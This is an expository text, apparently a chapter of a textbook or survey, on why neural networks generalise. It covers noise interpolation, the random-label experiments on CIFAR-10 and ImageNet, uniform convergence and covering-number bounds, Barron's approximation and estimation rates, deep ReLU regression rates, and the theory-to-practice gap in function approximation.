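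Suppose the five outputs in the running example are $\sin(2\pi x_i) + \xi_i$, where the errors $\xi_i$ are independent with variance 0.04. The sine wave is the best possible predictor, and its training error is 0.04 on average. A network with zero training error outputs exactly $\sin(2\pi x_i) + \xi_i$ at each sample input, so it has copied the noise. The network's mean squared error on fresh outputs at the same five inputs is 0.08 on average, because the copied noise and the fresh noise each contribute 0.04.

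The damage at other inputs depends on how the network connects the points. With straight lines between neighbouring points, which take a constant and four ReLU units, the expected population error is

$$0.04 + 0.023 + \tfrac23\cdot 0.04 \approx 0.089.$$

The first term is the noise level, the second is the error of the zigzag without noise, and the third comes from the copied noise. Increasing the number of evenly spaced points shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change the third, because each line segment still depends on only two noisy outputs. A network that followed the sine except in very narrow spikes at the sample inputs, where it copied the noise, would also have zero training error, but its population error would be close to 0.04.

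Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that, on noisy data, the gap between the population error and the training error of a perfect fit is at least the noise level, however large the sample. In the inequality that Jiao and colleagues use, the excess error is at most the approximation error plus the optimisation error plus $2S$, where $S$ is the largest such gap in the class. If the class always contains a perfect fit, $S$ is at least 0.04 in this example, so the inequality can never show that the excess error is below 0.08.

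### Networks that fit random labels

The bump and the noisy zigzag are networks built by hand. Zhang and colleagues, whose construction with $2n + d$ weights fits any sample, also tested trained networks. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with random ones. They then trained image networks on the true labels and on the random labels, with the same settings. Random labels have no connection to their images, so no network trained on them can predict the labels of new images better than chance, which is 10 percent.

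The table lists the results for networks trained without weight decay or any other explicit technique against overfitting. The reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, and the other two networks are fully connected. All four fitted 100 percent of the true training labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
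|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Each of these networks has more than twenty weights per image, so it is expected that some choice of weights fits random labels. More surprisingly, SGD found such weights with its settings unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues measured a training time only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and did so sooner than they fitted random labels on real images, possibly because random images lie further apart than natural images of the same class.

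A larger Inception network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11 percent, where chance is 0.1 percent. With the true labels, it classified 99.53 percent of the training images and 59.80 percent of new images correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily to 90 percent. Networks with zero training error on the same images can therefore have a test error anywhere from 14 to 90 percent. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, reports similar behaviour for most network architectures with more weights than training points.

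Explicit techniques against overfitting did not account for the difference. Without them, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 77.84 to 59.80 percent, mostly because of the missing data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Even with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network fit 91.18 percent of the random labels. With weight decay, however, AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

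### What the random labels rule out

The runs with true and random labels share the architecture, images, algorithm and training error, so any bound on the test error that depends only on these must be the same for both. To be valid for the random labels, the bound must be at least 90 percent, which makes it useless for the true labels.

This affects three standard tools. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which a network can produce all yes-or-no patterns, and it depends only on the class of functions. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs at the sample inputs. It is 1, the maximum, for a class that can match every pattern of signs. Uniform stability limits how much replacing one training example can change the trained network's predictions. It is a property of the algorithm that holds for all labels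 at once, so it cannot distinguish true labels from random ones.

This argument does not rule out bounds that use the labels or the trained network. Sterkenburg and colleagues give margin bounds, which depend on how clearly the network separates the classes, as an example.

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 update by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, presents the experiment as a test for any proposed explanation of good predictions. If a proposed measure has the same value on true labels as on random labels, it cannot be the explanation. The update drops an earlier remark that nobody had found a formal measure under which such large networks are simple. It keeps the conclusion that whatever makes training easy differs from whatever makes predictions good, since training is also easy on random labels. It also cites work since 2017 finding that fitting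 noisy examples exactly need not ruin predictions.

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, summarise the original result as showing that training performance tells us "nothing at all" about unseen examples. That is right if the training error is the only evidence. But the same networks predicted far better than chance when trained on the true labels, so a theory that explains this must also use some fact about the labels or the trained weights.

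Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already does this, and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. He shows that a Gaussian process, a kernel-based method much older than today's networks, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. The theory he relies on includes a bound for weighted functions. Before seeing the data, one gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ such that the weights sum to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ then satisfies

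$$\text{error rate on new inputs} \le \text{training error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $P(h) = 2^{-C}$, where $C$ is the length in bits of a description of $h$ in a suitable code, then networks with short descriptions get strong guarantees, however many weights they have. For $n = 50{,}000$, a network that fits all training labels and has a 10,000-bit description has an error rate of at most about 26 percent on new images. A network that fits random CIFAR-10 labels has to encode them, so its description is at least about 166,000 bits long. The bound is then about 107 percent, which guarantees nothing. The bound therefore distinguishes the two runs, as the 2021 test requires.

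Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this kind that appeal to simplicity. They argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, while the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. The weighted bound is consistent with this objection. It holds for any weights chosen in advance, even ones that favour complicated functions, so it gives no reason by itself to prefer simple ones. It does give a valid guarantee for a network that turns out to have a short description after training, but it does not explain why training on real images leads to such networks.

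### Small networks that memorise and predict badly

Even the smallest networks that can fit arbitrary labels can fit a sample without capturing the pattern behind it. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* for two classes of inputs in the unit cube, with every input of one class at least a distance $c$ from every input of the other. A network memorises a sample if its output has the right sign at every sample point. For every sample of $n$ points from a distribution with bounded density, some ReLU network with about $\sqrt n$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, memorises the sample and classifies at most 51 percent of new inputs correctly.

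The construction adapts the bit-packing networks of Vardi and colleagues, which return a stored label only if the input's integer matches a stored one. When the possible integers far outnumber the sample points, a new input almost never matches and gets a default output. Yu and colleagues choose the network's outputs outside the sample so that as many new inputs as possible get the wrong label.

A larger sample does not help, because the network grows with it. A network with about $\sqrt n$ weights can have a VC dimension of about $n$, and the classical theory then gives no guarantee about its error on new inputs.

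Yu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed width, there is an input dimension and a data distribution for which every memorising network of at most that width is at most 51 percent accurate, whatever the sample size. The cause is approximation error, because networks that are narrow relative to the input dimension are not universal approximators, however deep they are.

Good predictions become certain once the sample is large compared with the network. Yu and colleagues showed that for each of their distributions there is a number $W_D$ such that some network with at most $W_D$ weights memorises a sample of any size. Any method that always returns a memorising network of at most this size reaches an accuracy of $1-\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

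$$n \ge K\,\frac{W_D^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{W_D}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

for some constant $K$. The reason is that a fixed limit on the weights also limits the VC dimension. Conversely, no memorising method can guarantee high accuracy on all distributions from fewer than about $W_D^2/\ln^2 W_D$ points, up to a constant, and on some distributions the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. There is also a computational obstacle, since no polynomial-time algorithm always finds memorising networks this small unless P = NP.

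Larger networks avoid that obstacle. Yu and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that builds a memorising network with order $n^2d$ weights, where $d$ is the input dimension. For this method, $S_D\ln(S_D/\delta)/\varepsilon$ training points are enough, where the covering number $S_D$ is the smallest number of balls needed to cover all possible inputs. Each ball is centred on a possible input, and its radius is that input's distance to the other class divided by 3.1.

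For example, suppose the input is a single number, between 0 and 0.4 for the first class and between 0.6 and 1 for the second. Two balls cover each class, so $S_D = 4$, and 240 sample points guarantee 90 percent accuracy with 99 percent confidence. The guarantee is possible because the gap between the classes ensures that inputs close to a sample point share its label. With many input variables, however, the number of balls can be exponentially large, and on CIFAR-10 the method predicts worse than a network trained with SGD.

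### Why a high training error is more informative

If training error stays high even for the best weights, that is strong evidence that the class of networks will also do poorly on new inputs. Wu and Yang show that the sample size needed to detect a poor class this way does not depend on the number of weights or the number of inputs.

Assume that the sample consists of independent draws, and let $g^*$ be the network in the class with the lowest population error. The lowest training error in the class is at most the training error of $g^*$. Since $g^*$ does not depend on the sample, its training error is an average of $n$ independent squared errors, which is close to its population error when $n$ is large. So if the lowest training error is high, the population error of $g^*$ is probably high, and that of every other network in the class is at least as high.

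Suppose that the squared errors of $g^*$ never exceed 1 and that the lowest training error in the class is 0.3. By one of Wu and Yang's bounds, about 950 points are then enough to conclude with 99 percent confidence that no network in the class has a population error below 0.2. The number of weights doesn't affect this calculation. However, the calculation requires the true minimum of the training error, and an algorithm that stops above the minimum can make a good class look poor.

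A low minimum training error gives much weaker evidence, because the network that attains it depends on the sample. Among very many networks, some may fit the sample by chance, and the averaging argument for $g^*$ does not apply to them. In the extreme case of random labels, the Inception network reached zero training error, although no network can classify more than 10 percent of new images correctly.

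A low training minimum does show that the class contains a good network if the training error is close to the population error for all its networks at once. Wu and Yang prove that this is very likely if the sample is much larger than

$$\frac{1 + d_B}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $d_B$ is the box dimension of the class. The box dimension measures how fast the number of small balls needed to cover the class grows as the balls shrink. If the squared error changes at a limited rate as the weights change, $d_B$ is at most the number of weights. Using the number of weights for the small Inception network and a tolerance of 0.1 gives about 165 million images, before any constant factor, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

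Testing a trained network on points not used in training avoids this problem. The network was chosen without those points, so it is a fixed function with respect to them, as $g^*$ is with respect to the training sample. A network that misclassifies a tenth of all inputs has about one chance in 38,000 of classifying 100 out of 100 fresh points correctly.

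## When does a growing network learn the function from growing data?

Joining noisy points with straight lines fits the noise as well as the function, and the resulting error does not shrink as the sample grows. A network of fixed width keeps some approximation error however large the sample. A network whose width keeps growing, but more slowly than the sample, avoids both problems.

The sine wave shows how this works. Take $n$ evenly spaced inputs with noisy outputs of variance 0.04, divide $[0,1]$ into $m$ equal parts, and put the kink of one ReLU unit at the start of each part. Least squares then chooses only the $m$ output weights and the constant. The possible lists of outputs form an $(m+1)$-dimensional subspace of $\mathbb{R}^n$, and the best fit is the projection of the labels onto it. Because the noise is spread evenly over all $n$ dimensions, the projection keeps a share $(m+1)/n$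 of it. The mean squared distance from the sine at the sample inputs, averaged over the noise, is therefore

$$\text{approximation error} + 0.04\,\frac{m+1}{n}.$$

The approximation error is at most about $6.5/m^4$, the error of a zigzag through the function's exact values. With 1,000 points, 15 units bring the total error below 0.0008. With 999 units, the network fits every point and the total error is 0.04, the full noise level. For the total error to approach zero, $m$ must tend to infinity while $m/n$ tends to zero.

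Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) measured this trade-off on trained networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They trained networks on 100 samples of 100 points in the plane and split the error into squared bias, the squared distance between the average network and the best predictor, and variance, the spread of the networks around their average. When a sine curve separated the two classes cleanly, networks with 15 hidden units did best. When the labels near the curve were random, networks with one hidden unit did best. With five hidden units and random labels, the variance was about 0.13 and the squared bias about 0.05. On noisy handwritten digits, as width increased, bias fell and variance mostly rose, though variance dipped for the largest networks. They attributed the dip to convergence problems and early stopping.

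### Where universal approximation enters

A method is consistent if its population error tends to the lowest possible value as the sample size $n$ grows. Least squares over all continuous functions at once can be inconsistent, because that class is too rich. *Connectionist Nonparametric Regression* (White, 1990) proved consistency for networks with one hidden layer whose width and weights grow slowly with $n$. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar growing sequence of classes, which statisticians call a sieve. The paper limits the number of sigmoid units, the sum of the absolute output weights, and the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit, and lets all three limits tend to infinity with $n$.

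Geman and colleagues outline the proof. Let $\hat g_n$ be the network with the lowest training error in the class for sample size $n$, let $f_0$ be the conditional mean, and let $S_n$ be the largest gap between training and population error over all networks in the class. Fix a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$.

1. By universal approximation, some network $g$ has a mean squared distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from $f_0$.
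2. The width and weights of $g$ are finite and the limits tend to infinity, so the class contains $g$ once $n$ exceeds some $n_0$.
3. From then on, because $\hat g_n$ has no optimisation error, the inequality that Jiao and colleagues use gives
$$R(\hat g_n) \le R(g) + 2S_n \le R(f_0) + \varepsilon + 2S_n.$$
4. If $S_n$ tends to zero, the population error eventually stays below $R(f_0) + 2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, it tends to $R(f_0)$.

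The proof uses universal approximation only in step 1. The mean-square version, which Hornik proved for every distribution of the inputs, is enough, so $f_0$ need not be continuous. The theorem does not bound $n_0$, which depends on the unknown $f_0$, so the proof yields no convergence rate.

The rest of the result depends on other assumptions. The sample must consist of independent draws from the distribution of future inputs, the outputs must not take extreme values too often, and $\hat g_n$ must have the lowest training error in its class or exceed that minimum by an amount that shrinks to zero. Shen and colleagues prove that limiting the weights also makes the class compact, so a best fit exists and the weights cannot diverge.

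The learned function converges, but the weights need not. Suppose the target is a single sigmoid unit and the network has two. The network can match the target by giving the second unit an output weight of zero, or by having both units compute the same function and split the output weight in any proportion. Shen and colleagues point out that no amount of data can distinguish these settings.

For classification, the lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes risk. Farago and Lugosi's *Strong Universal Consistency of Neural-Network Classifiers* (1993) proves that if the number of hidden units grows at a suitable rate with the sample size, the error rate of the network that makes the fewest training errors converges to the Bayes risk with probability one, for every distribution of inputs and labels. By universal approximation, a large enough network $g$ can closely approximate $p(x)$, the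 probability of the first class at input $x$. Choosing the first class whenever $g(x) > 1/2$ then gives an error rate at most $2\,\mathbb{E}|g(X) - p(X)|$ above the Bayes risk.

Even for a universally consistent method, no single sample size is enough for every target. By the no-free-lunch theorem, if the inputs are uniform over $10n$ values, then for every algorithm there is a way to assign two labels to those values that gives an expected error rate of at least 45 percent after $n$ examples, although the Bayes risk is zero. A consistent method eventually learns each of these targets, but at every $n$ there are others it has not yet learned. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour prediction are also universally consistent, so consistency is not a reason to prefer networks over them.

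### Capacity

It remains to show that $S_n$ tends to zero. The law of large numbers is enough for a network chosen without the sample, but $\hat g_n$ depends on the sample, so the proof needs a uniform convergence bound, which holds for all networks in the class at once.

Suppose first that the class contains only $K$ networks and that their squared errors lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two errors of a given network differ by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Adding up these probabilities over all $K$ networks shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

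$$S_n \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on $K$ only through its logarithm. A network with 10 inputs and 29 hidden units has 349 weights. If each weight can take 1,000 values, there are $K = 10^{1047}$ networks, but $\ln K$ is only about 2,411. With 100,000 points, $S_n$ is at most 0.11 with 99 percent probability.

For weights that vary continuously, the covering number replaces $K$. It is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. Rounding the weights to a fine grid produces such a list. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, proved that for large networks no list is much shorter. For fully connected ReLU networks of width $m$ and depth $L$, both at least 60, with weights of size at most $B$, where $B \ge 1$, the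 logarithm of the covering number lies between two constant multiples of

$$m^2L\,\bigl[L\ln((m+1)B) + \ln(1/\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

The factor $m^2L$ is roughly the number of weights, and the bracket is roughly the number of digits each weight needs.

In classification only the labels matter, so the weights need no limits. A threshold unit can split $n$ points in at most about $n^d$ ways, so $m$ units produce at most about $n^{dm}$ patterns. For each pattern, the output unit receives $m$ numbers per point and can split the points in at most about $n^m$ ways. The network therefore produces at most about $n^{m(d+1)}$ labellings of the sample, and $m(d+1)\ln n$ replaces $\ln K$. For a fixed number of inputs, $S_n$ tends to zero if $m\ln n/n$ does. The VC dimension summarizes this count in a single number, which can exceed the number of weights. Maass (1994) proved that some threshold networks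 with two hidden layers and $W$ weights have a VC dimension of order $W\ln W$. This disproved a popular conjecture that a network's capacity cannot exceed the sum of its units' capacities.

With squared error, large weights do matter, because they can produce spikes between the sample inputs that make $S_n$ infinite. If the absolute output weights of a sigmoid network add up to at most $V$, its squared errors can be of order $V^2$, and the bound on $S_n$ grows by the same factor. The argument then requires $mV^4\ln n/n$ to tend to zero, provided the limit on the incoming weights grows no faster than a power of $n$. A width of $m = n^{1/4}$ with $V = n^{1/8}$ satisfies this.

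Limits on the weights can even replace the limit on the width. By the averaging argument behind Barron's approximation theorem, a network of any width whose units have outputs between −1 and 1 is within a mean squared distance of $V^2/M$ of some network with only $M$ units. When $V$ is fixed, extra width therefore adds little capacity. In 1996 Bartlett proved a bound for sigmoid classifiers with $l$ layers in which the absolute weights of each unit add up to at most $A$. Up to logarithmic factors, their error rate on new inputs exceeds an estimate based on the training data by at most order

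$$(cA)^{l(l+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}}$$

for a constant $c$. The width does not appear, but the bound grows very quickly with depth. With two layers it contains $A^3$, and with four it contains $A^{10}$.

### Barron's balance

To get a rate, we need a bound on the approximation error at each width $m$, not just the existence statement in step 1. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, used his own bound of order $C_f^2/m$, where $C_f$ measures how strong and fast the waves in the target are. (This paper measures frequency by summing the absolute values of the frequency vector's entries instead of taking the vector's length.) The inputs lie in $[-1,1]^d$ and the outputs in a known interval, to which the network's output is clipped. The network's weights come from a fine grid.

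Rounding leaves about $md\ln n$ for the logarithm of the number of candidates. The Hoeffding bound would turn this into an estimation error of order $\sqrt{md\ln n/n}$, but squared error allows a better result. Suppose all outputs lie in $[0,1]$ and a network $g$ has mean squared distance $\Delta$ from $f_0$. The difference between their squared errors on a point is

$$(Y-g)^2 - (Y-f_0)^2 = (f_0-g)(2Y-f_0-g),$$

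which has mean $\Delta$ and variance at most $4\Delta$. The closer $g$ is to $f_0$, the less the comparison between them fluctuates. Over $n$ points and $K$ candidates, the largest fluctuation is of order $\sqrt{\Delta\ln K/n}$. A bad candidate can look better than $f_0$ only if this exceeds $\Delta$, which requires $\Delta$ to be at most of order $\ln K/n$. The estimation error therefore shrinks like $\ln K/n$ instead of its square root.

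Barron's bound on the expected mean squared distance from the target is accordingly of order

$$\frac{C_f^2}{m} + \frac{md}{n}\ln n.$$

The first term falls with width and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

$$m = C_f\sqrt{\frac{n}{d\ln n}}, \qquad\text{where the sum is}\quad 2C_f\sqrt{\frac{d\ln n}{n}}.$$

Take $C_f = 1$, $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$. A target with $C_f = 1$ stays within 1 of its value at the centre of the cube, so even a constant has a mean squared error of at most 1. Up to constant factors, the bound gives:

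| Width | Approximation term | Estimation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.006 | 0.206 |
| 29 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.151 | 1.152 |

At a width of 1,000, the network has 12,001 weights, far fewer than the number of points, yet the bound is worse than the guarantee for a constant function. With a million points, the best width rises to 85 and the sum falls to about 0.024. With ten million points, the best width is 249 and the sum is about 0.008.

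The best width depends on $C_f$, which nobody knows in advance. Barron therefore adds a penalty to the training error, proportional to the code length of the weights divided by $n$, and chooses the width that minimizes the sum. The resulting network's error is at most a constant times the smallest achievable sum of approximation error and penalty, and the constant is 2.5 for one choice of penalty. He also reports that McCaffrey and Gallant, who wrote *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks*, extended the result to weights that vary continuously.

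Barron compared his rate with the minimax rate for smooth functions, which describes the smallest worst-case error any method can guarantee over a class of targets. For functions of $d$ inputs with $s$ bounded derivatives, the minimax rate is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. With ten inputs and one derivative the exponent is 1/6, so cutting the error tenfold takes a million times as much data. Under Barron's bound it takes somewhat more than a hundred times as much. The exponents are equal when $s = d/2$, which for ten inputs means five derivatives. A large $C_f$ cancels the advantage of Barron's rate because the required sample grows with the square of $C_f$.

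### Deep networks and composed functions

Many targets are built in stages from functions of a few variables each. Schmidt-Hieber's *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2017) shows that deep ReLU networks can exploit such structure. Suppose that each component function has at most $t$ inputs and $\beta$ bounded derivatives, with $\beta \ge 1$. With Gaussian noise, the mean squared distance from the target is then of order

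$$\varphi_n = n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+t)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no method has a better worst-case rate over this class. If the components differ, the one with the slowest rate determines $\varphi_n$. The total number of inputs $d$ affects the constants but not the exponent.

The theorem requires a bounded output, weights of size at most 1, a depth of order $\ln n$, and a width of at least order $n\varphi_n$. Only about $n\varphi_n\ln n$ weights may be nonzero, and finding the best fit includes choosing which ones. This sparsity limits the network's capacity, so the layers can be wide. Wavelet methods, which combine fixed local waves, cannot match the rate for composed functions.

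For example, a function of ten inputs might combine them two at a time through functions with two derivatives each. Then $\beta = t = 2$ and the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, compared with $n^{-2/7}$ for a general function of ten inputs with two derivatives. At 100,000 points these rates are about 0.0005 and 0.037. However, the theorem's bound for depth of order $\ln n$ also contains a factor of $\ln^3 n$, which is about 1,500 at that sample size. If constants are ignored, the bound drops below $n^{-2/7}$ only beyond about 100 billion points.

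Logarithmic factors can thus determine whether a rate is informative at realistic sample sizes. Ou and Bölcskei used their tight covering number bounds to remove a factor of $\ln^6 n$ from the best earlier bound for deep networks on functions with limited slope. At 100,000 points that factor is about 2.3 million. The remaining rate, $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, is the minimax rate, so for these functions the best fit in a suitable class of deep networks is as good as any method up to a constant factor. They also show that optimal regression and optimal approximation by deep networks are systematically related, which unifies several earlier results.

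### Best fits that training may not find

Most of these theorems concern the network with the lowest training error, or the lowest penalised error, in a controlled class. Geman and colleagues state that their consistency argument covers this minimiser, not the output of gradient training. If training stops above the minimum, the optimisation error must be added to the inequality in step 3. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem also includes the optimisation error, and shows that it determines the population error when it is larger than the statistical error.

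The guarantees for fitting and for estimation also apply at different widths. Barron's network for 100,000 points has 29 hidden units, far too few to fit noisy outputs exactly. No theorem ensures that gradient descent finds the best weights at that size. Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches zero training error, but only with many more hidden units than points. At that width, $S_n$ is at least the noise level, so the consistency proof fails.

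Farago and Lugosi gave an algorithm that finds the best classifier in polynomial time when the width and the number of inputs are fixed. But consistency requires the width to grow, and an exact search over all ways of splitting the sample then takes more than polynomial time.

More recent work proves consistency for procedures that a computer can carry out. Drews and Kohler (2024), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, train many small networks in parallel by gradient descent, with far more weights than data points. The resulting estimate is universally consistent if the random starting weights are suitable, the step size is small enough, and the number of steps is slightly more than the reciprocal of the step size. The short training run plays the role that slow growth in width plays in White's theorem. For classification, *Universal consistency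 and minimax optimal rates of neural network classifiers* solves a problem that earlier work had left open by giving a computationally feasible sequence of wide and deep networks whose risk converges to the Bayes risk with probability one for every distribution.

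## If a function is easy to approximate, can it be learned from few samples?

The convergence rates of Barron and Schmidt-Hieber assume something about the target itself, such as that its high-frequency components are weak or that it is built from smooth functions of few variables. One could instead assume that a small network approximates the target well. Suppose some network with 100 weights stays within 0.0001 of the target everywhere. Values at 100 suitable points determine a polynomial with 100 coefficients, so one might hope that a few hundred exact values of the target are enough to find a function about as close to it as that network.

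### Trained networks against polynomials

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested how close training comes to the accuracy that approximation theorems guarantee. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on the exact values of known functions at up to about 1,000 random points. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 20 units to 20 hidden layers of 800 units. Training used Adam in single precision and stopped when the training error fell below $5\times10^{-7}$ or after 50,000 passes through the sample. Some runs used double precision, a tolerance of $5\times10^{-16}$ and up to 200,000 passes. Each result is an average over 20 random samples, and the error is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the target.

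The competing method, compressed sensing, starts from about 3,000 candidate polynomials and looks for a combination that fits the sample while keeping a weighted sum of the absolute values of its coefficients small. Keeping this sum small favours combinations with few terms.

| Target | Inputs | Compressed sensing | Best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\exp\bigl(-(\cos x_1 + \dots + \cos x_8)/64\bigr)$ | 8 | nearly 8 correct digits | at most 3 correct digits |
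| A less smooth function that depends unequally on its inputs | 8 | error of about 0.02 | error about five times smaller |
| 1 if $x_1 + \dots + x_d \ge 0$, otherwise 0 | 2 and 4 | does not converge | at most 2 correct digits |

Networks therefore did worst relative to the alternative on the very smooth function, where the approximation theorems are strongest. Even in double precision, they typically reached no more than four correct digits on smooth functions. The jump in the last row is also easy to approximate in theory, using an increasingly steep ramp, but the trained networks' weights never grew large enough.

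The comparison somewhat favours compressed sensing, because Adcock and Dexter set that method's error allowance from the target's true coefficients, which a user would not know. They also tested only one family of architectures and expect some variations to do better.

Compressed sensing recovered the smooth function to nearly eight digits from the same kind of data, so the sample was not the obstacle. Adcock and Dexter also proved that a network can match compressed sensing on analytic targets, meaning functions that equal a convergent power series around every point. They constructed an architecture and a penalised training error such that every minimiser satisfies the same error bound. The hidden layers have fixed weights and compute polynomials, and training adjusts only the output weights. The procedure is compressed sensing written as a network, so it does no better than the original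 method and also does badly on functions with jumps.

### The best rate any algorithm can guarantee

For other targets the sample itself is the obstacle. To make this precise, fix a number of layers $L \ge 3$, which means at least two hidden layers, and a number $\alpha > 0$. Let $U^\alpha$ be the set of all functions $f$ on $[0,1]^d$ such that for every $n$ there is a ReLU network $g$ with $L$ layers and at most $n$ nonzero weights, none larger than 1 in size, that satisfies

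$$\max_x |f(x) - g(x)| \le n^{-\alpha}.$$

Membership in $U^\alpha$ guarantees how fast the error falls as weights are added, which universal approximation does not. With $\alpha = 2$, ten weights are enough for an error of 0.01 and a hundred for 0.0001.

Now let an algorithm evaluate the target at $N$ points of its choice and return any function it likes, after unlimited computing time. Its guaranteed error is the largest error it makes on any target in $U^\alpha$. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2023), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved that for the best algorithm, the guaranteed uniform error falls like $N^{-\beta}$, where

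$$\beta = \frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lfloor L/2\rfloor,$$

up to factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any power of $N$.

The exponent stays below $1/d$ for every $\alpha$. With ten inputs, halving the guaranteed error therefore takes more than $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many samples. With the same ten inputs, four layers and $\alpha = 2$, the exponent is 1/20 and halving the error takes about a million times as many samples, although 1.4 times as many weights are enough to halve the approximation error. If the number of layers is unlimited, no positive exponent is possible.

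A lookup table with one entry per sample point already achieves the exponent $1/d$ for every function of limited slope. Knowing that tiny networks approximate the target is therefore no more useful for guaranteeing a small uniform error than knowing a limit on its slope.

### Hiding a bump between the samples

The proof uses a version in $d$ dimensions of the triangular bump that leaves the training error at zero. For a centre $y$ and a number $M$, let $t_j(x_j)$ be a tent that is 1 at $x_j = y_j$ and 0 at distance $1/M$ or more. Each tent takes three ReLU units. Two more units in a second hidden layer combine the tents:

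$$\vartheta(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1), \qquad s = t_1(x_1) + \dots + t_d(x_d) - (d-1).$$

At $y$, all the tents are 1, so $s = 1$ and $\vartheta = 1$. If at least one coordinate is $1/M$ or more away from $y$, its tent is 0 and the others add up to at most $d-1$, so $\vartheta = 0$. The function is therefore zero outside a cube of side $2/M$. If the weights can be large, $3d+2$ hidden units are enough, however small the cube is.

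Let $k$ be $N^{1/d}$ rounded up, and divide $[0,1]^d$ into $(2k)^d$ equal cells. There are at least $2N$ cells, so the $N$ sample points leave at least half of them empty. Put a bump $h\vartheta$ of height $h$ into an empty cell, using $M = 4k$. The algorithm receives $N$ zeros whether the target is $h\vartheta$ or $-h\vartheta$, so it returns the same function for both. As in the lower bound on the number of weights, its error on one of them is therefore at least $h$.

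It remains to find how high the bump can be if it has to belong to $U^\alpha$. Two conditions limit it:

- Weights of size at most 1 make steepness expensive. With $n$ weights in $L$ layers, the slope is at most of order $n^\gamma$. The bump has slope $hM$, so $h$ can be at most of order $n^\gamma/M$.
- Networks with fewer than $n$ weights may be unable to produce the bump at all. The zero function then serves as the approximation, with error $h$, which the definition of $U^\alpha$ allows if $h \le n^{-\alpha}$.

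The bump is highest when the two limits are equal, which gives $n = M^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$ and a height of order $M^{-\alpha/(\alpha+\gamma)}$. Since $M$ is of order $N^{1/d}$, the height is of order $N^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ as above.

Choosing the points at random does not help. For any $N$ points, at least half of the cells are empty, so a bump in a randomly chosen cell contains none of the points with probability at least one half. The bound therefore covers stochastic gradient descent and Adam with random starting weights and random samples.

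The same balance shows that the rate is achievable. An algorithm can evaluate the target on an even grid and return any network with $n$ weights that matches the values to within about $n^{-\alpha}$. Any two such networks are close at the grid points, and because their slopes are at most of order $n^\gamma$, they are also close between them. The theorem gives no efficient way of finding such a network.

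### Polynomials cannot hide

A polynomial in one variable of degree below $N$ that is zero at $N$ distinct points is zero everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree below $N$ therefore cannot agree at all $N$ sample points, so the $N$ values determine the polynomial.

Consider the functions of $d$ variables that polynomials of degree $k$ approximate to within order $k^{-\alpha}$, which are roughly the functions with $\alpha$ bounded derivatives. A polynomial of degree $k$ has on the order of $k^d$ coefficients, so the error with $W$ coefficients is of order $W^{-\alpha/d}$. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out the classical result that the error with $N$ samples has the same exponent and is of order $N^{-\alpha/d}$. With $d = 10$ and $\alpha = 20$, halving the guaranteed uniform error takes about 1.4 times as many samples.

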